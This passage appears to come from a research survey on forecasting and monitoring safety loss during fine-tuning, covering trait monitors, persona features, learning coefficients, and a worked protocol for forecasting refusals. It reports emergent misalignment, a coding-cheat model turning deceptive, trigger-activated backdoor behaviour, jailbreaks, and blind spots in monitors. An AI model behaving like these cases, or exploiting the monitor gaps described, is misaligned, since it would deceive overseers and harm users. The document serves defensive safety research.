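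Movement along this axis also doesn't identify the dangerous runs. Two runs of one model moved about equally far along it, but one ended with 4.0% misaligned answers and the other with 29.2%. Hunter and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of 24 traits. Models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait the training targeted, and in one model this general drift led back toward its pretrained base version.

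Nghiem and colleagues controlled for this by training each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the models, the harmless training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous training. The seven-trait monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. It evidently responds to the content of the training data as well as to how far the activations move.

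The monitor fared worse when the training differed more from the runs used to fit it:

- **Full fine-tuning.** After calibration on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights.
- **A larger model.** On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting on that model's own runs reduced this to 16.4%.
- **Fewer dangerous examples.** Without the harmful-advice datasets it missed 7.6%. When the researchers also removed the one other dataset that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68.0%.
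- **A model that was already misaligned.** It failed to detect the problem, and refitting did not make it reliable.

A monitor that uses neutral prompts could also miss a trait that appears only in special circumstances. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to questions without it. The models behaved maliciously when the trigger was present and almost normally otherwise. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover hidden triggers like this.

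### Features found without naming a trait

Alternatively, a sparse autoencoder can find the directions automatically. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used one with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice, ranked the features by how much their activity rose, and tested whether adding the direction of each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations made it misbehave. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

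In the main experiment, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had selected the feature by studying misaligned models, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast for new models would be.

A better sign is that the feature's activity increased substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test. At higher shares of bad data, the misalignment score rose as well. This doesn't show that the feature gives a warning during a training run, because each share of bad data produced a separate, finished model.

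The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. This model, too, scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive. This is the best evidence here that an indicator can respond to a trait other than the one it was selected for. But it is a single case, and both traits are kinds of bad conduct that may share a cause.

Wang and colleagues also ranked features by how much they changed on the training data alone, without any test for misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the top 100. Someone would still have to recognise these as the important ones, and the size of the change may be little help. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied several open models and found no correlation between how much a feature shifted and how strongly it could cause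 misalignment. Watching only for features whose activity rises would also miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features whose activity falls, and restoring some of them made misaligned models behave well again.

### Abrupt transitions

If a model's behaviour changed at a definite moment, a developer could watch for that moment. Physicists describe such transitions with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other, such as the overall magnetisation of the Ising model. The share of misaligned answers is the obvious candidate for a model's order parameter, but it can make gradual change look sudden.

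Many studies have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls from 60 to 50, 40 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%. A plot of this share over time looks like a transition, even if the average rating fell at a constant rate.

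An internal measurement could avoid this problem. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and others produced emergent misalignment with a very small LoRA adapter, whose main parts are two lists of numbers, and reported a sharp transition during training. They tried to detect the transition from changes in the direction the adapter was moving. For each step t, they measured the displacements from the adapter's position at t to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between these displacements is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction.

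Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, then retrained the model on good advice and again on bad. They reproduced the misalignment, and the cosine spiked at around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in the misalignment rate. In the later phases the spike did not recur, and the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether training was making the model better or worse.

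Noise may explain some of this movement. If successive steps were independent, the displacements before and after t would be roughly at right angles, so their cosine would be near 0 even without a transition. The replication covers only one model, uses mainly one kind of data, and tests behaviour only every 25 steps. The misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues compare with the spike also appear to come from their run with larger adapters. Their result is still a good reason not to rely on this signal, because a usable alarm would have to work in a setup this close to the original.

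They also found that differences in answer length can mislead studies of transitions in behaviour. At first, just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, replaced the misalignment rate with a smoother quantity, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Because this margin has a gradient, Nadaf could calculate how the first step of fine-tuning would change it on each prompt. The calculated changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes over up to 375 steps.

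This forecast is real, but it mostly predicts which prompts are easy to shift and barely distinguishes bad data from good. The first step on insecure code raised the margin about 7% more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. Harmless chat pointed toward misalignment more strongly than insecure code did. After training, the models given insecure code misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, and those given the teaching version in 4.5% to 8.0%. An alarm based on this first step would therefore also go off for harmless datasets.

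Nadaf has stronger evidence that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original model that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so blocking may have reduced misalignment partly by preventing the model from learning the task.

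### Predicting one behaviour from another

Developers can also skip the internals and use one behaviour to predict another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same trait in others. If p is the rate in the training subject and q the rate in another subject, they found approximately

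Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, for example, a model that is unsafe in 50% of its medical answers would be unsafe in 31% of its answers on the other subject, and at 90% the prediction would be 70%.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the same line. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The predictions for sycophancy are excellent, while those for unsafe advice are useful but have large errors.

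The rate of unsafe behaviour in the training subject does not always determine the rate in other subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour usually spread less than when they trained only the first three. In one pair of subjects, β was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. A developer who changes which layers to train therefore needs to fit a new line.

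The method also covers only the trait and subjects in the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently, and that particular behaviours can change a lot even when the overall rate is low.

Repeated behavioural tests can still catch a problem in time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. A developer using a test that could detect the misalignment could have stopped training at that point.

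### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers an indicator that doesn't require choosing a trait. The theory studies degeneracy, which means that some changes to the weights near a solution leave the loss unchanged. The local learning coefficient λ measures it by how quickly the volume of good nearby settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it, then for small ε

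V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases.

With one weight and a loss of w², the good settings run from −√ε to √ε, so V is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, V is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. The second minimum is more degenerate and has a lower λ. Rescaling the weight so that the loss becomes (10w)² changes c but not λ, but it makes the sharpness 100 times larger. The coefficient therefore avoids one of the main problems with using flatness to compare solutions.

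Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead let the weights move randomly near their current values, while the loss and a penalty on distance from those values limit the movement, and record how much the average loss rises. A small rise indicates a low λ. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training, and the estimates are stable if the penalty is strong enough.

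Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate in a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | which token tends to follow the current one |
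| 900 to 6,500 | common short phrases, and the use of word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | parts that look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The coefficient fell during the third stage, even though new structure was forming in the network. A monitor that tracked only increases would have been misleading at this stage. Hoogland and colleagues do not have a full explanation for the fall.

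The study found similar stages with other random seeds, which is evidence that the boundaries are real. But it located the boundaries by smoothing the curve of a finished run, and only then looked for matching changes in the model. It did not measure how often boundaries appear without any important change, and the last stage may be such a case.

The coefficient could be useful for safety because it could reveal a change nobody had thought to look for. However, Hoogland and colleagues expect it to show only large changes, such as learning to use earlier text. A new response to a few rare requests hardly affects the average loss, so it might not affect the estimated coefficient either. Even when the coefficient reveals a change, someone still has to work out what changed.

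### Forecasting a known change

The third and fourth stages suggest a forecast, because the parts that look back to the previous token develop before the parts that copy. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Copying typically appeared 975 steps after the look-back score passed 0.10. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within that window in all 15 of the other runs. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

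Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new networks. It was correct for all 10 runs of a wider model trained on data with less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so a fixed number of steps would have failed. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio: copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. The window based on this ratio was correct in all five runs at another new learning rate.

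To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy, because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15 networks in the original set. Howe then designed a language in which looking back one token is useful in its own right, and the alarm went off falsely for all 10 networks trained on it that could not learn to copy. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the outputs removed all 10 false alarms.

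An earlier part of the project, on networks that suddenly start to generalise long after fitting their training data, also tested a probe that needs no knowledge of what the network is learning. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be mainly detecting the changes that Howe had made to the training. The successful forecast relied on knowing which part of the network forms first, and nobody knows this for most of the capabilities that worry safety researchers.

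## Tests a reduced description should pass before safety relies on it

Howe's forecast of copying is more trustworthy than most other indicators of changing behaviour, because Howe fixed the rule in advance, applied it to new networks and built a language to set off false alarms. Few reduced descriptions of training have gone through tests like these. Six tests would cover the main ways such descriptions have failed. They are worth doing in order, because a description that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones.

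### Comparison with a null model

The researcher builds a null model, a process that lacks the claimed structure, and analyses it in the same way as the network's training. The description fails the test if the null model shows the same pattern.

A fair null model shares the ordinary features of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a random walk of limited length with momentum, which most optimisers have, puts even more of its variance in the first few principal components than a plain walk does, so a plain walk would be too easy to beat. A pull toward a centre has the opposite effect. If each step removes a fraction α of the distance from the centre, a high-dimensional walk settles at a distance of about

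1/√(α(2 − α))

step lengths. For α = 0.01 this is about 7, which the walk nearly reaches within 200 steps. After that its variance spreads more evenly over the components.

For a forecast, the null model can be a constant guess. If 95% of fine-tuning runs leave refusals intact, someone who always predicts "intact" is right 95% of the time, so a monitor has to do better than that.

### Matched states

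A reduced description works only if the current values of the quantities it tracks are enough to predict their future values under a given training procedure. Researchers can test this by preparing models that match on those quantities but differ as much as possible otherwise, then training them identically. The description fails if the tracked quantities diverge by more than a change of random seed would explain, as happened when 278 transformers with nearly equal loss went through the same fine-tuning.

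The theorems of Wang and colleagues suggest a version of the test that needs only one model. The researcher nudges the weights in a direction that leaves the kept quantities unchanged, and checks whether their rates of change also stay the same. In the two-weight network, moving from (2, 0.5) to (2.02, 0.495) leaves the output at 1.00 but raises K from 4.25 to 4.33, so the output alone is not closed. But moving from (1, 1) to (1.01, 0.99) raises K only from 2 to 2.0002. The test has to cover many points, because a researcher who tested only that one would wrongly conclude that the output is closed.

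Evidence from language models conflicts on whether pretraining loss is enough to predict later performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs at several scales and with several ways of expanding the training data all fell on one curve relating loss to later performance. But *Nexus* (2026) presents a training method that reaches nearly the same loss as ordinary training and does better on later tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models that differed only in weight decay had similar losses but performed differently after fine-tuning. Loss may therefore be a good enough summary when only the data and scale vary, but it may be a poor one when the training method varies or more training follows.

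Measures aimed at safety can fail this test badly. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmless datasets that scored almost the same on a candidate predictor of lost safety, 0.91 and 0.94. After training, the models failed to refuse 69% and 5% of harmful requests, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but attributing such a large gap to the random seed would require strong evidence.

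### Registered forecasts

Someone who knows how a run ended can nearly always find a quantity that seemed to predict it. To avoid this, the researcher should publish the variable, the threshold and the scoring rule before the run starts. The forecast should also state how far ahead it predicts, because small errors can grow exponentially over time. The forecast fails if the outcome falls outside the stated margin of error, or if the null model predicts the outcome just as well.

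Fine-tuning seems especially hard to forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a task in which a predictor must match two training curves to the two sets of training settings that produced them. Guessing is right half the time. Predictors trained on other projects' runs reached 68% for pretraining and 59% for reinforcement learning, though the uncertainty range for the second figure extends down to 50%. None beat chance on fine-tuning. The fine-tuning test had only 70 pairs, many from related runs, so it could have missed a modest ability.

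### Intervention on the kept variable

A quantity can track a process without controlling it. For example, the dominant subspace contained most of the gradient but accounted for little of the learning. To test for control, a researcher changes only the variable that the description keeps and checks whether the behaviour changes with it. The description fails if the behaviour stays the same, or if changing an unrelated variable changes the behaviour just as much.

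*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) comes close to such a test for the probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal. In five models, harmful fine-tuning cut this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence called SafeHold kept it at 0.34–0.77, and the models were safer. But SafeHold also reduced how far fine-tuning rotated the models' internal representations, from an average of 54° to 20°, so either change could explain why the models were safer.

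The internal directions associated with refusal are another candidate control variable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on just ten harmful examples quickly shifted these directions while the attack success rate rose, and proposes preserving them during fine-tuning. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could fine-tune four copies of a model on the same data, protecting the opening probability, the internal directions, both or neither. The opening probability would fail as a control variable if models began with a refusal and then complied.

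### Transfer to new conditions

Next, the researcher repeats the registered forecast on a larger model, on new data and with a different optimiser, changing one of these at a time and keeping every fitted constant the same. If the forecast works only after refitting, its range of validity does not include the new condition.

New data is probably the hardest of the three. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models' losses token by token. Changing the optimiser or architecture shifted the loss by about the same amount on every token, but changing the source of the training data could alter which tokens had relatively low loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the relation between training loss and loss on other tasks depends strongly on the pretraining data and hardly at all on the architecture. This makes the effects of fine-tuning harder to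 forecast, since each customer brings different data.

A description may not even carry over to a repeat of the same training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fixed their predictions in advance, then compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. For each model, they measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded, then correlated these rates between models.

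| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Seed of the later training, including safety training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |

Even when a pretraining run was repeated with its original seed on different hardware, the resulting model was only slightly more like the original than one trained with a new seed. The data still accounted for about half the variation in models' average failure rates. A forecast of the overall failure rate could therefore apply to a new pretraining run even if a list of the requests most likely to cause failure no longer did.

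### An alarm for leaving the range of validity

The last test is whether users can tell when to stop trusting the description. The researcher defines a quantity meant to warn that the description is breaking down, then deliberately pushes some training runs past the point where it does. The warning fails if it doesn't trigger when the predictions go wrong, and it is of little use if it triggers constantly.

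*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) shows how a theory can estimate when its own reduced description will fail. It studies two-layer networks that learn to imitate another network of the same kind. Early in training, a few collective variables are enough to describe the learning, because the overlaps between learned and target features follow a bell curve. This stops being true as individual neurons start to specialise, and the theory estimates when that will happen. Users therefore know roughly when to switch to another description, though only for this idealised kind of network.

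### A worked protocol for refusals

Suppose a company lets customers use LoRA to fine-tune one model with eight billion parameters. A tenth of the way through each run, the company wants to forecast whether the finished model will still refuse harmful requests. The numbers of runs and requests below are one reasonable choice, but the company would have to fix them in advance.

The kept variable can come from Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*. For each of a set of requests with known safe answers, they calculate

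Δ = log p₀ − log p

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the safe answer and p is the current model's probability. At Δ = 0.1, the probability has fallen by about 10%. Let v be the share of 500 monitoring requests for which Δ is above 0.1. A run passes the check if v is at most 5%. Entesari and Fazlyab use these two thresholds to restrain fine-tuning, so the company would still have to find out whether they are any good for forecasting.

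To measure the outcome, the company gives the finished model 1,000 other harmful requests that the original model refused in all 20 of 20 tries. The run counts as broken if the finished model complies with more than 10 of them. The forecast is that at most one in 20 runs that pass the check will be broken.

1. **Calibrate.** Fine-tune on 60 datasets, about half of them of kinds known to weaken refusals. Adjust the thresholds, then freeze them.
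2. **Compare with null models.** On the same runs, try to predict the outcome from the training loss, the distance the weights have moved and a constant guess. Stop if any of these does as well as v.
3. **Match states.** Choose 20 pairs of datasets that give nearly the same v at the checkpoint, and fine-tune on each dataset with three seeds, for 120 runs. The description fails if outcomes differ clearly more within pairs than between seeds.
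4. **Register and run.** Publish the frozen rule. Then fine-tune on new datasets, in the same mixture and with one run each, until 59 runs have passed the check.
5. **Intervene.** Take 20 datasets that broke the model and repeat the runs while holding v below 5%. If the models still break, v is a symptom and not a cause.
6. **Transfer.** Repeat step 4 with a larger model, with full fine-tuning and with a different optimiser, without refitting.
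7. **Set the alarm.** Issue no forecast if the learning rate, the length of the run or the distance moved lies outside the range seen in step 1. Check this on 20 runs that deliberately go outside it.

Step 4 needs 59 passing runs because, if 5% of passing runs broke, the chance of finding none broken among 59 would be just under 5% (0.95⁵⁹). If none is broken, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of passing runs break. Seven or more broken runs would refute the forecast, since a true rate of 5% would produce that many less than 3% of the time. One to six would leave the forecast unproven, and the company should not use it.

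The mixture of datasets matters too. If only 2% of all runs broke, a useless check that passed every run would still have a 30% chance of passing 59 runs with no broken ones among them.

The third step needs several seeds because fine-tuning results vary between runs. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs with the same data and settings gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

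For the intervention, the company could use the method of Entesari and Fazlyab, which alters each update only as much as needed to keep safety losses within a limit. They drew their test requests from the same collection as the safe answers they used to set the limit. The company's 1,000 requests should come from elsewhere, so the company can test whether the protection extends to unfamiliar requests.

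### Rare failures

Even if the forecast passed every test, an intact run could still end in a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests.

Rare failures can be severe even when average damage is low, just as they can when average loss is low. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting the average still allows damage on some requests to far exceed an acceptable amount. With the average Δ limited to 0.1, for instance, one request in 100 could have a Δ of 9 if the rest did not change, making its safe answer about 8,000 times less likely.

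They therefore limit the share of requests with large damage. To make this usable in training, they replace the share with a smoother quantity. With the settings in their main experiments, this limits the average Δ to 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that gains on some requests cannot cancel losses on others. Their good results may therefore come from this very strict limit on the average rather than from special attention to the worst cases.

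Testing a model directly also has limits. A model that fails at rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this probability is 0.05 when p = 0.0099, so a perfect score still allows a failure rate of nearly 1% at 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

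The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 300. A perfect score in English is weak evidence about other languages or long conversations, and weakest about an attacker who keeps trying new prompts until one works.

Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model has never given one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, using the finding that −log p for the riskiest prompt in n falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent of ten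 has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of ⅔, and the pattern continues:

| Number of prompts | Harmful-answer probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but a release with 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

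In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time. These results are impressive for such a long extrapolation, but the method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. The forecast also applies only to one finished model, so a developer would have to remeasure the probabilities after fine-tuning.

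### Learning mechanics

Two research programmes hope to make reduced descriptions more reliable, one through average-case predictions and the other through guarantees. Simon and colleagues, who favour average-case predictions, argued in April 2026 for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on the branches of physics that describe motion. They want the theory to be humble, meaning "solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot".

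The programme already has results that practitioners use or can easily check. For example, a theory of SGD as a noisy continuous process correctly predicts that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged. Image generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, which suggests that some properties of training are common to many systems.

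Much of the rest is still a proposal. Nobody can reliably predict a scaling law's exponent from the data and architecture before fitting the law. Many theorists treat a finite network as an approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they could not get any other way.

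The link to safety is also mostly unproven. One route is through interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. For instance, monitors built on trait directions assume that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Learning mechanics might show when that assumption holds, but for now researchers have to test it in each model.

### Scale-aware interpretability

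Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want bounds that hold even for improbable, catastrophic disturbances. Borrowing from renormalization, they propose to sort a network's features from coarse to fine and discard the fine ones. The guarantee would be that, given the coarse description, no disturbance among the discarded features can change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount ε. If the guarantee held, a developer would know that the discarded features could not produce dangerous behaviour of the chosen kind.

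So far this is a research agenda. Its proponents have proposed two tools but not yet developed them: a toy model in which researchers know the true hierarchy of features, and a general instrument for extracting such hierarchies from real networks. They hope to repeat the history of sparse autoencoders, which grew from a toy model into a practical instrument. Related experiments have been encouraging but small. *Renormalization Redux*, a post about the same approach, describes a method that predicted significantly better than the infinite-width theory it corrects. But the experiments used MNIST digits, and the post warns that the results are unlikely to extend to models that need richer learning.

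Greenspan and colleagues warn that the approach could fail if researchers sort the features along the wrong scale or cut them off at the wrong level. It could also fail if a feature is "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect. In a simple example from physics, the value of m that minimises −½tm² + ¼um⁴ is √(t/u). With t = 1, shrinking u from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises m from 10 to 100, and setting u to zero leaves no minimum. In a language model, the counterpart might be a feature that is barely active on ordinary text but controls the response to a rare trigger.

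They also admit that the largest models may require too much computation, and that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real ones. The guarantee also covers only disturbances confined to the discarded features, whereas fine-tuning can change the coarse ones too. It could therefore help a developer inspect a finished model, but it would not by itself show that the model will remain safe when a customer trains it further.

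### Whether conduct has simple laws

Critics of both programmes can object that safety depends on high-level conduct, such as honesty or obedience, which may follow no simple law. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple, general law, or at least appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity.

They reply that theories of small parts of training are already useful, and cite scaling laws, rules for setting learning rates, better optimisers and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. They also compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three.

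This defends the research well but gives only weak support for using it in safety decisions. Except for tracing outputs to data, the examples mainly help developers train more capable models for less money. The objection also goes too far if it means that behaviour never follows simple laws. Mukherjee and colleagues found one such law, a linear relationship between unsafe behaviour in one subject and in another, although it holds only for a narrow range of training and nobody has derived it from a theory of the weights.
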